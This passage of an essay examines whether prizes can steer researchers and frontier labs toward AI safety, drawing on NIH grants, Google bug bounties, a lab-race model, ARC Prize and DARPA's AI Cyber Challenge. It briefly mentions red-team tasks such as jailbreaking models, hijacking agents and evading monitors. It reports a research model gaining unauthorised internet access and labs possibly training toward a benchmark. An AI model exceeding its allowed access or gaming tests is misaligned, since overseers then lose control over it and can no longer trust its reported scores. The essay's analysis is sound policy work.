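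Comparing the two effects implies that a scientist needs about four times the expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation further from their earlier work. A draft abstract, posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. The appendix to the final paper keeps the fourfold increase, but the published abstract gives no dollar figure. The draft's figure still looks about right, since the average first-year award in one of Myers's samples was about $400,000, and quadrupling that would add $1.2 million.

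One standard deviation is a small change in direction. Myers's example is a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in the same species would be a close next project, and a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be an average one. The fourfold increase in funding is what it would take to get the virologist to choose the HIV-like virus over dengue. In Myers's slides, the elasticity is about 0.1, so 10 percent more expected funding changes the similarity of a scientist's work by about 1 percent.

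The true price may be somewhat lower. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls for areas where the agency has no active grants. Scientists may have avoided some of these areas because they found them dull or unpromising, in which case the estimate includes compensation for an unattractive subject as well as the cost of changing direction.

Prize winners can keep the money, while an NIH grant mostly pays for staff and equipment, so a dollar of prize money should be more tempting, though it is also much less certain. Biomedical scientists own specialised equipment, with single items often costing more than $100,000, whereas AI researchers can rent the same chips for almost any project. Expertise is hard to transfer in either field. Someone who has spent ten years on computer vision can probably learn interpretability fairly quickly, but would take much longer to contribute to the theory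 of corrigibility.

### What the NIH got for the extra money

Myers also estimated how much research the grants produced, and concluded that targeted grants may more than make up for their extra cost because more productive scientists pursue them.

A funder would not have predicted this from the applicants' earlier records. Applicants in both groups had published an average of about 17 papers as first or last author before applying, and the targeted applicants' papers had appeared in slightly less prominent journals. Afterwards, the targeted applicants published 10.3 such papers on average and the open applicants 9.0. These are raw averages that include people who won nothing, so they don't show the effect of the grants. But they suggest that a call can attract good people whom a funder would not have picked from their publications.

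Winners of targeted grants also tended to stay with the subject they had moved to, according to Myers, so a prize sponsor who pays once for a change of direction may get several more years of work on the new subject. Myers cautions that the results apply to targeted calls on the scale the NIH used at the time. A much larger call would have to attract scientists whose work is less related to the subject, and each of them would presumably cost more.

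### What happened when Google raised its bounties

Google pays outsiders who report security flaws in its products. In July 2024 it raised the rewards in its main bounty programme, which had hardly changed since 2013. The maximum for flaws in the most important systems went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least important stayed the same.

Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, used Google's internal records to compare the 18 months before the July 2024 reward increase with the six months after it. Over those two years, 487 people found 957 flaws. To separate the effect of the reward from any existing trend, Wang and colleagues fitted one line to the monthly numbers before the increase and another to the numbers afterwards, and tested for a jump between them. They also looked at two other Google programmes that kept their old rewards.

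The table gives the supply elasticity for each kind of flaw, meaning the percentage change in findings when the average reward paid changes by one percent. Tier depends on how important the attacked system is, and severity depends on the attack itself. Google's reviewers mark exceptionally good reports as high merit.

| Kind of flaw | Found per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity | 95% interval |
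|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 | 0.09–0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 | 0.08–0.58 |
| High merit | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 | 0.36–5.39 |
| Top tier | 0.3 → 3.3 | – | 7.24 | 2.20–32.44 |

Across all flaws, the number of findings rose by only 37 percent when the average reward almost tripled. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may already have been finding most of the easy flaws, so extra pay could not produce many more. The response to higher rewards was much stronger for the top tier and for high-merit reports, where there was more left to find.

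The top-tier elasticity is based on very few flaws. The study's percentages imply that researchers found about six in the 18 months before the increase and about 20 in the six months after it, while the average payment slightly more than doubled. The interval is wide because a few more or fewer flaws would change the result greatly. Even at its lower end, findings rose more than twice as fast as the reward. The interval for high-merit reports includes 1, so their number may have risen proportionally more or less than the pay.

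The top tier also provides the best evidence that the money caused the increase, because it is the only category in the table with a statistically clear jump in July 2024. High-value findings did not rise significantly in the two programmes that kept their old rewards. Publicity from a separate bounty programme that Google launched for its cloud products in October 2024 may also have contributed. When Wang and colleagues left out the cloud flaws, the increase in the total disappeared, but the increases in top-tier and high-merit findings remained.

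### Who found the extra flaws

Some of the increase came from existing participants, who found more top-tier flaws and wrote more high-merit reports. They seem to have given up some less valuable work to do so. The share of findings in Tier 2, the second-lowest of the four tiers, fell from about 29 percent to about 14 percent. Google wanted this change, but a sponsor of safety prizes might not.

Newcomers also contributed, although the number joining each month stayed about the same. A small group of them were much more productive in their first six months than earlier newcomers. Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of bounty hunter. Most find a flaw by chance while using a product and report it for a modest reward, and a higher reward makes little difference to them. Professionals rely on bounties for much of their income and go where the work pays best.

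The new professionals may have come from other companies' bounty programmes, though the data are not enough to confirm this. If they did, Google's gain was partly another company's loss. A company can ignore that loss, but a government that wants more safety research in total cannot count a researcher's move between useful safety projects as a gain.

Higher rewards also go to people who would have reported flaws anyway. Google's monthly payments, calculated as the average reward times the number of findings, rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000. For the extra money, Google got 13 more flaws a month, at about $11,500 per additional flaw, nearly three times the new average reward. That is still very little compared with what a lab pays its researchers, and the top-tier flaws among the additional ones were worth far more to Google than the average.

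These findings describe human effort in 2024. Wang and colleagues ended their main analysis that December because AI tools began to change the field in 2025, first by flooding programmes with worthless reports and later by finding real flaws.

### Why bounties are a poor guide to open research

The security researchers did not have to change subject, which is probably the main reason they responded so much more strongly than Myers's scientists. Someone who could break into a minor Google system already had most of the skills needed to attack an important one, and the higher reward made it worth looking harder.

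Bounties also carry less risk than most prizes. Google publishes a list of maximum rewards and pays for every valid new finding, so participants compete only if they find the same flaw. Its engineers can usually check a report by repeating the attack. Most new participants never find a valid flaw, but they might spend only a few evenings trying, while an unsuccessful alignment project might cost them a year's pay.

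Bounty hunters also have good reason to believe that trying harder will improve their results. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, in which higher rewards worked if the workers believed that effort would improve the result. A theorist trying to prove that a powerful AI system will accept correction cannot know whether another six months would help, or whether a proof exists at all.

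Bounties therefore suit AI safety tasks that resemble finding software flaws. These include getting a model to break its own rules, hijacking an AI agent and evading a monitor meant to catch bad behaviour. People already do this kind of work, and a sponsor can check the results. For open problems in alignment, Myers's estimate is probably the better guide.

### Scientists who accept lower pay

Researchers also accept less money for work they like. Scott Stern tested this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing job offers to biologists finishing postdoctoral posts. The jobs differed in how much freedom they gave the biologists to do and publish science.

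Comparing different people's salaries can hide researchers' willingness to accept lower pay for scientific freedom. Suppose everyone would take 20 percent less for a job with that freedom. An average biologist could earn $100,000 without it or $80,000 with it, and an outstanding one could earn $150,000 or $120,000. Employers gain more from giving freedom to the outstanding biologist, so they are more likely to offer it. If only the outstanding biologist takes a job with freedom, that biologist earns $120,000 and the average one earns $100,000, so freedom seems to come with higher pay.

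Stern avoided this problem by comparing several job offers made to the same person. Within these comparisons, jobs with more science paid less, even when Stern excluded academic jobs. The result depends heavily on this method.

Myers's slides give the model behind the study. The salary a scientist is offered is

w = γ + γ(φβ − α)S

where γ is the scientist's ability, measured as pay in a job without science, and S is 1 if the job includes science and 0 if it doesn't. The scientist's taste for science is α, the employer's gain from it is β, and φ is the share of that gain that goes to the scientist. If α is larger than φβ, the scientist takes a pay cut. In the example above, α could be 0.3 and φβ 0.1. The method assumes that every offer was serious, that all the employers had the same opinion of the scientist's ability, and that people with several offers resemble people with one.

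Researchers differ widely, however, in how much they value publishing. *The Price of Silence* surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists on how much extra pay they would need to take an industry job that restricted publishing. Some needed no extra pay. People who cared more about money needed a smaller premium, as did those who saw publications mainly as a way to get a better job. Those who wanted to advance knowledge needed a larger premium, as did the most able and best trained.

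This is encouraging for prize sponsors because a prize can let entrants choose their own approach and publish everything, while frontier labs keep much of their research secret. If AI researchers resemble these life scientists, such a prize should appeal most to able people who care about the knowledge itself. They would accept a smaller prize than their lab pay suggests, though some would still want full compensation.

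### Refused offers and pay cuts in AI

The AI labour market offers more dramatic examples, but they are much weaker evidence. In July 2025 WIRED reported that Meta had approached more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and that none had accepted. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that summer that many of its staff had also turned Meta down. Anthropic's Ben Mann said colleagues stayed because they saw a chance to affect humanity's future there, whereas at Meta they saw a chance to make money.

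Other researchers accepted Meta's offers, including several prominent ones from OpenAI. Bloomberg reported that Ruoming Pang, who led the team building Apple's AI models, left for a Meta package worth more than $200 million. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, also eventually joined Meta. Nobody has published a count of offers made and refused, and executives have a reason to talk about the people who stayed.

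Refusing may not have been a sacrifice either. Investors valued Anthropic at about $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September, so employees who kept their shares through that summer gained a lot of money. Many of them were probably also already so rich that another $50 million would have changed their lives little. Their refusals are almost no evidence of how a postdoc earning $60,000 would respond to a prize.

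Researchers who moved to lower-paid safety work are better evidence. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work on language models at OpenAI, left in 2021 to found a small non-profit and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the equivalent British institute, which advertised research salaries far below lab compensation. Neither has said publicly how much income he gave up, but it was probably a great deal.

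When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing shares he had already earned by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. The shares were worth about $1.7 million, according to the New York Times, and made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition and he kept the shares, but he could not have counted on that when he refused.

Not everyone who leaves a lab over safety accepts lower pay. Jan Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic, which also pays very well. His move shows where he preferred to do safety research, but not how much pay he would give up to do it.

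### Does money matter little, or only when the work appeals?

Money seems to influence what skilled researchers work on. Google's bounty hunters responded strongly to a higher reward, and Myers's scientists applied more often to funding calls that offered more money. Stern's biologists accepted lower pay in exchange for scientific freedom, but they didn't work for free. The refused offers and Myers's low elasticity could mean that the effect of money is small.

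The other reading is that money gets skilled people to change direction when the new work also appeals to them and they can already do it. This fits nearly all of the evidence. Google offered more for a type of work that people had already chosen, while the NIH asked scientists to leave subjects they knew. The AI researchers who refused Meta would have had to leave colleagues and a mission they valued, though some people in the same position accepted. Nobody has run a comparable study on AI safety researchers, so the main uncertainty is whether they have the same tastes as biologists and bounty hunters.

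On this reading, the break-even purse varies among lab researchers. The earlier team of five needed a $60 million purse at one-in-ten odds. If they liked the work enough to do it for $150,000 a year each, with the same $1 million compute bill, they would need $17.5 million. People who found the subject unattractive, or had to learn it first, would need more than $60 million.

A sponsor can also attract skilled researchers with a smaller prize by choosing a problem close to their existing work. Monitoring AI agents is close to the work security engineers already do, and the mathematics of corrigibility may be close to the work of decision theorists. The same prize would attract far fewer security engineers to the corrigibility problem, or decision theorists to the monitoring problem.

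## Can a purse change what a frontier lab works on?

A lab can also enter a prize as a company by assigning staff and compute to the problem. Its researchers then keep their salaries and shares, so the break-even calculation for individuals does not apply. The lab instead gives up whatever those people and chips would otherwise have produced.

### What it costs a lab to move resources

On money alone, moving resources to a prize problem pays if

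V × Δp > R

where V is the purse, Δp is the increase in the lab's chance of winning, and R is the value the lab loses by taking the resources away from their present use.

OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so shifting 1 percent of that to a prize problem would cost $500 million. A $10 million purse would justify shifting at most $10 million, or 0.02 percent of the budget, even if that raised the lab's chance of winning from zero to 100 percent.

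The added chance of winning will usually be much smaller. Suppose a lab's safety team is already working on the problem and has a 60 percent chance of winning. If another $500 million of compute would raise that to 70 percent, the purse has to exceed $5 billion to justify moving the compute. If the team is certain to win without the extra compute, the sponsor pays for work the lab would have done anyway.

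R is hard to estimate. The price of compute is a reasonable starting point, because a lab that can rent more chips could use them for the prize without displacing other work. When chips are scarce, prize work displaces other work, and the lab loses whatever that work would have earned, which may be far more than the price of the compute.

R can also be lower than the price, because the lab may want the safety result for its own reasons. A lab that has divided its compute sensibly gains about as much from its last dollar of safety work as from its last dollar of anything else, so a very small shift to safety costs it almost nothing. Larger shifts cost more, because the lab does the most useful experiments first. Suppose the value of an extra dollar of safety compute falls steadily from $1 to 50 cents as the lab moves its 1 percent. The lab gets $375 million of value from the $500 million and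 loses $125 million. This applies only if the sponsor wants roughly the work the lab would have chosen next.

A purse can redirect staff more easily. If the earlier team of five lab researchers raised the lab's chance of winning a $20 million purse by 30 percentage points, the prize would, on average, cover their $6 million cost. But labs hire researchers because they expect them to be worth more than their pay, and a lab that is short of good people might not spare five of them just to break even.

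### Gan's model of the race between labs

Labs are already competing for a much larger reward than a safety prize. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which the "prize" is the extra profit that goes to whichever lab ends up leading the market.

The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses top human experts in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the rest serves customers. Compute doubles every six months, and better models speed up research, so progress is fastest near the end.

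Speed is dangerous in the model because safety researchers learn over time, so a faster lab reaches each level of capability with less safety knowledge. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. But speed also brings a lab's profits forward and improves its chance of becoming the leader. The baseline has three labs, and leadership makes up half of the industry's value at the end of the period. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of becoming the leader, compared with one in three if all the labs are level.

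Gan calculates how much danger a month of delay must remove before a racing lab will accept it. With N labs, this hurdle is

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much leadership depends on arriving early, and π is leadership's share of the industry's value. The baseline values are N = 3, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The first term is then 0.75 percent and the second 7.5 percent, so a racing lab accepts another month only if it cuts the cumulative hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. (Cumulative hazard is the monthly risk added up over the whole period.)

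A common rule would set the same research share for every lab, chosen to maximise their combined value. Its hurdle is only r, or 0.25 percent. Some lab will win leadership however fast they all go, so the labs gain nothing by speeding up together. The rule is also based on all the danger that speed adds, while each racing lab considers only its own third.

| Case | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
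|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with leadership decided by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs taken from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and Gan set κ so that racing labs choose 50 percent. The 69 months is a result of the model, and none of these figures is a forecast.

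The results depend heavily on κ, which nobody has measured. If κ is half as large, labs put 8 percent of their compute into capability research and take 29 months. If it is twice as large, they put in 95 percent, the model's maximum, and take under 15 months. The length of the takeoff matters less. When racing labs take 36 months, a common rule lengthens that to 84 months.

It is also unclear how much of the danger comes from competition for leadership. Replacing that competition with a lottery closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule. But if Gan first makes each lab count all the danger it adds, ending the competition closes only the last 39 percent. With a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, these figures fall to 69 and 20 percent. If that chance is below about 12 percent, or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no value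 of κ makes racing labs choose 50 percent.

The model's main weakness on the question of moving lab resources is that it leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoff. A real lab that moves chips from customers to research loses sales. The finding that rivalry makes labs go faster holds in all the cases Gan reports, but the exact numbers deserve little weight.

### Adding a safety purse to the model

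Gan doesn't consider a safety purse, so this is an inference from the model. Suppose a sponsor pays for a safety result, and a lab's chance of winning doesn't depend on how fast it develops stronger models. The purse then adds the same amount to the lab's payoff whatever share of its compute it puts into capability research. A month's head start is worth as much as before, the hurdle stays at 8.3 percent, and that share stays at half.

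A purse could slow the race if the sponsor withheld it until the end of the takeoff period and paid it only if no catastrophe had happened. Every lab would then have more to lose, and leadership would be a smaller part of what was at stake, which lowers π. Suppose, for illustration, that leadership is worth $600 billion and each lab has another $200 billion at stake whoever leads, which keeps the baseline's ratio. A $24 billion purse that each lab was equally likely to win would lower the hurdle only from 8.25 to 8.1 percent. Getting the labs to halve their research share, to 25 percent, would take about $280 billion. The takeoff period would then last 22 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 66 percent.

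A purse might also get labs to spend more on safety without slowing down. In Gan's test, every lab has to double the share of compute it spends on safety, to 10 percent. Racing labs then raise capability research from 50 to 59 percent, taking the compute from customers, because better safety knowledge makes speed less dangerous. The probability of catastrophe still falls, to 67.5 percent. At OpenAI, the extra 5 percent of compute for safety would cost $2.5 billion a year.

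### A small purse that labs seem to chase

The ARC Prize looks like a counter-example. Its organiser, a foundation set up by the AI researcher François Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, runs contests on ARC-AGI, a series of tests that measure how well an AI system learns something new from very little information. In the first two versions, the solver works out from a few pairs of coloured grids the rule that turns one grid into the other. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of simple video games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people.

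The first contest, in 2020, had a $20,000 purse and drew 913 teams, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The 2026 purse was $2 million. ARC Prize requires winners to publish their code and methods for anyone to use, and it cuts off internet access during scoring, which excludes models such as GPT and Claude that run on their developers' servers. A frontier lab could therefore enter only with something it was willing to give away. If a method improved the lab's best model, R would include the value of keeping that method secret, which is surely more than $2 million.

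Yet labs compete for high scores without any chance of the money. The foundation tests their models separately from the contest and publishes the results. On ARC-AGI-3, these have risen very quickly:

| Model | When | Standard set-up | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
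| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | By December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The March and July figures for the standard set-up come from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, except Claude Opus 5's, which comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The September scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A provider adapter is software that uses the developer's own system to keep a model's private reasoning from one move to the next. On the standard set-up, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes.

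*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the contest's own results came out on 4 December. The foundation awarded nearly $1 million, including about $450,000 to Yi-Chia Chen, who scored 91.25 percent on ARC-AGI-2. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) says Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Tufa Labs came first on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56 percent, but nobody won the $700,000 grand prize for that test. GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score but was not eligible.

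### Did the labs aim at the test?

There is some evidence that prizes have changed what companies work on, mostly from earlier versions of the ARC contest. After its 2024 contest, with a purse of just over $1 million, ARC Prize (2024) said it knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had changed their priorities to work on ARC-AGI. Several large corporate labs had also told it about new internal projects. This is the best evidence that a small purse can change companies' priorities, but it is the organiser's own account, and the companies may have wanted the attention more than the cash.

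OpenAI used the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles to train its o3 model, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) quotes. The model scored 75.7 percent, or 87.5 percent with 172 times as much compute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the result with the foundation at a launch event (ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). Such publicity can help a company sell a new model. By 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI were all reporting ARC-AGI scores in the documents they publish with new models, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

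The foundation suspects that labs went further. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that frontier models probably had this kind of practice on the first two versions, "either incidentally or intentionally". As evidence, it describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC, and still referred to the colours that ARC uses for those numbers. The model had clearly seen ARC puzzles in training, but they are all over the internet, so this doesn't show that Google added them to the training data to raise its score.

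General improvement probably explains most of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores. Official scores come from games that the foundation keeps private, and its designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. The models also seem to have had much of the ability before the scores rose. Zeng and colleagues reached 99 percent on the public games with two Claude models available in July, without retraining them. Their software has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game and use it to plan.

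OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a more direct attempt to raise a score. Puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result, OpenAI staff read its games and found that the official software deleted the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves from long games. They switched on two settings that OpenAI already used in its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

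The Decoder compares that 38.3 percent with Claude Opus 5's 30.2 percent. The comparison is too favorable to OpenAI, because the Claude score appears to come from the hidden games, on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 percent. Chollet accepted the new settings as fair because OpenAI had not developed them for the test and any customer could use them.

OpenAI was therefore willing to spend some staff time on a better score, but that is a very small commitment. Running GPT-6 Astra through the hidden games on the standard set-up cost about $26,000, which is what OpenAI spends on compute in 16 seconds. When a lab's ordinary work already produces most of the score, R is close to zero and a little publicity is enough to motivate the rest. The ARC results don't show that a lab would redirect $500 million to win a prize.

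ARC-AGI also measures capability, so the work that raises a lab's score mostly makes its products better too. In the terms of Gan's model, a lab that does well on the test also improves its chance of commercial leadership. A safety prize has this advantage only where customers will pay for safety, as they will for AI agents that outsiders can't hijack.

### What has made labs slow down

In autumn 2026, two labs paused or delayed important work without any prize. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei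 said no incident had prompted the delay.

Nobody has published what either decision cost. If OpenAI's pause left a tenth of its compute idle for 11 days, the cost was about $150 million, more than the largest of the three reference purses. The true cost could be much lower, since the company may have used the chips for other work.

These decisions make sense in Gan's model if the labs came to believe that a month of delay would remove more danger than they had thought. An incident, unlike a purse, can change that belief. The labs also had commercial reasons, because a model that escapes its developer's control can lead to lawsuits, new laws and lost customers. Two cases, explained by the companies themselves, aren't enough to show which motive mattered more.

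Government pressure has also influenced labs, at least on paper, without a purse. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, outside audits and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast labs develop AI, so Gan expects it to reduce risk somewhat without slowing the race.

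A delay at one lab may do little to slow the others. In the model, when one of the three labs cuts its capability research to the level a common rule would set for all three, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 percent to 35. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, while the common rule would reduce it by about four times as much.

### How large the purse would have to be

The purse needed to change what a lab works on depends on how much of its resources the lab would have to redirect and how much that would raise its chance of winning. The figures in the table are based on the price of compute and OpenAI's $50 billion budget.

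| What the lab moves for a year | Cost | Purse if the chance rises by 50 points | Purse if it rises by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five researchers and $1 million of compute | $6 million | $12 million | $60 million |
| 0.1% of compute | $50 million | $100 million | $500 million |
| 1% of compute | $500 million | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| 5% of compute | $2.5 billion | $5 billion | $25 billion |

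A $20 million government prize might attract a small team from a lab if the problem needed little compute and the team had a good chance of winning. Even a $100 million prize would lead OpenAI to redirect only a thousandth of its compute, and only if doing so raised its chance of winning from low to above 50%.

Moving 1 percent of a lab's compute would take a purse of at least $1 billion, ten times the largest reference purse. A purse of $250 million might be enough if the lab wanted the result for itself and lost only $125 million by moving the compute. The required purse will also rise with the labs' budgets. If OpenAI's spending averages $140 billion a year from 2027, as its target implies, 1 percent will cost $1.4 billion a year and the purse will have to be $2.8 billion.

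## Whom do prizes recruit?

The most fully documented recent prize in a field close to AI safety is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. Teams had to build software that could find and repair security flaws in other people's code without human help. The purse totalled $29.5 million, according to DARPA's *AIxCC*.

DARPA paid the money in three rounds. In March 2024, seven small businesses received $1 million each to start building their systems. That August, the top seven teams in a semi-final received $2 million each. In the August 2025 final, Team Atlanta won $4 million, Trail of Bits won $3 million and Theori won $1.5 million, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

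| Team | Home base | People | Small-business award | Semi-final | Final | Total | Computing costs in the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Georgia Tech | 46 | – | $2 million | $4 million | $6 million | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | Security company, New York | 14 | $1 million | $2 million | $3 million | $6 million | $39,600 |
| Theori | Security company, Texas | – | – | $2 million | $1.5 million | $3.5 million | $31,800 |
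| Shellphish | Arizona State University | – | $1 million | $2 million | – | $3 million | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Northwestern University | About 15 | $1 million | $2 million | – | $3 million | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | Research company, Minneapolis | – | $1 million | $2 million | – | $3 million | $7,200 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | Texas A&M University | – | – | $2 million | – | $2 million | $75,400 |

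The figures for computing costs come from Trail of Bits (2025). The remaining $3 million in prize money went to three small businesses whose own teams did not reach the final.

DARPA had paid out 71 percent of the prize money before the final began. The semi-final awards worked rather like grants, since they gave each finalist $2 million for another year of development whether or not it later won.

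### Who entered the AI Cyber Challenge

*SoK*, a study of the whole contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), reports that 42 teams competed for the seven places in the final. CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* gives the number as 90, which may include teams that registered but never competed. Universities led four of the finalists and companies led three. Two of the university teams, Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug, had also won small-business awards through affiliated companies.

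Few of the finalists whose backgrounds are known were new to this kind of work. Many members of Team Atlanta had competed in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a similar contest that ended in 2016. Tyler Nighswander of Theori had been on the winning team. He says in DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025) that Theori's members had won a leading hacking competition eight times. Lacrosse updated a system it had built almost ten years earlier.

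The contest drew security experts into AI, a neighbouring field that was new to many of them. Taesoo Kim, the Georgia Tech professor who leads Team Atlanta, says in OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that the team tested the available language models at the start and found them unusable. The team relied on traditional methods until the semi-final, then tested the models again and rebuilt much of its system around them.

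The contest rewarded dependable engineering at least as much as research. Zhang and colleagues tested a standard fuzzer, a program that feeds software many different inputs until something crashes, on the final's 63 planted flaws, and it found 34 of them under laboratory conditions. They conclude that a system that applied standard techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. The systems built by Trail of Bits and Theori appear to have stopped working partway through the final, while Team Atlanta's kept scoring to the end. A sponsor who wants a contest to identify good researchers has to make sure that the scoring rewards research.

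### What the finalists spent and earned

Each finalist could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models in the final. *ATLANTIS*, Team Atlanta's technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), lists a further $250,000 per team for development, made up of $100,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 in model credits from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each company therefore gave $350,000 across the seven teams. Three practice rounds added $140,000 per team, so a finalist had about $525,000 of free computing on top of its winnings.

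Most teams used only part of their allowance for the final. Together they spent about $359,000 of a possible $945,000, including $82,000 on models, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. OpenAI spends that much on compute in less than four minutes. Only Team Atlanta came close to using its whole cloud budget, though some teams would have spent more if their systems had not broken down.

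The larger sacrifice was time. In the blog post *Two-year Recap*, lkmidas (2025), a core member of 42-b3yond-6ug, says that about 15 people worked full time on the team's system for the final. They largely gave up coursework, other research and hacking competitions. Kim says that Team Atlanta had no time to publish for two years, a serious loss for doctoral students who will need publications to get academic jobs.

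Dividing each team's winnings by its members gives a rough idea of what the work paid:

- **Team Atlanta:** $6 million among the 46 people named on its report comes to about $130,000 each, or $65,000 a year over two years.
- **Trail of Bits:** $6 million among the 14 people in Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* comes to about $214,000 a year each.
- **42-b3yond-6ug:** $3 million among 15 people comes to $100,000 a year each.

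The three teams averaged $100,000 per person per year, a tenth of what a typical lab researcher earns. That is also less than the $150,000 assumed earlier for an academic or non-profit researcher, even though these teams did better than most of the field.

These figures don't show what anyone took home. Some people worked on only part of the contest, and a company or university may keep the winnings. Trail of Bits, for instance, is a company with salaries to pay. Team Atlanta gave $2 million, half of its final prize, to its laboratory at Georgia Tech for research, scholarships and the cost of running its system on public software. Excluding that money, its average falls to about $43,000 a year.

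Employers bore much of the cost. Kim and colleagues thank Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, KAIST and POSTECH, and say that the team could not have given its time without their support. If the 46 members had each worked half time for two years, at a full-time cost of $150,000 a year, their employers would have spent $6.9 million, more than the team won. The prize money attracted Team Atlanta partly because other organisations were willing to keep paying its members, which is support that an independent researcher doesn't have.

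### What the winners did next

All seven finalists published their systems as open-source software, which DARPA required before paying them. DARPA and ARPA-H then offered each team up to $200,000 more for installing its technology in software that hospitals and other critical services use. They pay this in steps of $10,000, which gives teams a reason to continue after the contest.

Representatives of the three winning teams told reporters that they planned to put most of the prize money into further research or commercial products. Four of Kim's doctoral students started a company to check smart contracts, which are programs that move digital money automatically. Kim also says that many technology companies approached the team and that some members joined large firms.

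Kim joined Microsoft and is on leave from Georgia Tech. Kim told Microsoft in an interview that after the victory "we thought about which company to join". Georgia Tech's *Professor Kim Leads New Cybersecurity Initiative at Microsoft* says that Kim's group at Microsoft includes other former members of Team Atlanta. The group built a system for finding security flaws, and it scored 96 percent on a standard test when Microsoft combined it with two AI models. Microsoft trains its own AI models, though it is best known as a partner of OpenAI. It had supported the contest with cloud credits and expert advice.

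Others stayed in universities. Eight members of Team Atlanta besides Kim still listed Georgia Tech as their affiliation in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 study. KAIST lists another, Haein Lee, as a doctoral student in 2026. Nobody has published a full list of where the 46 went, so anywhere from a handful to more than half may have left for industry.

### The driving challenges

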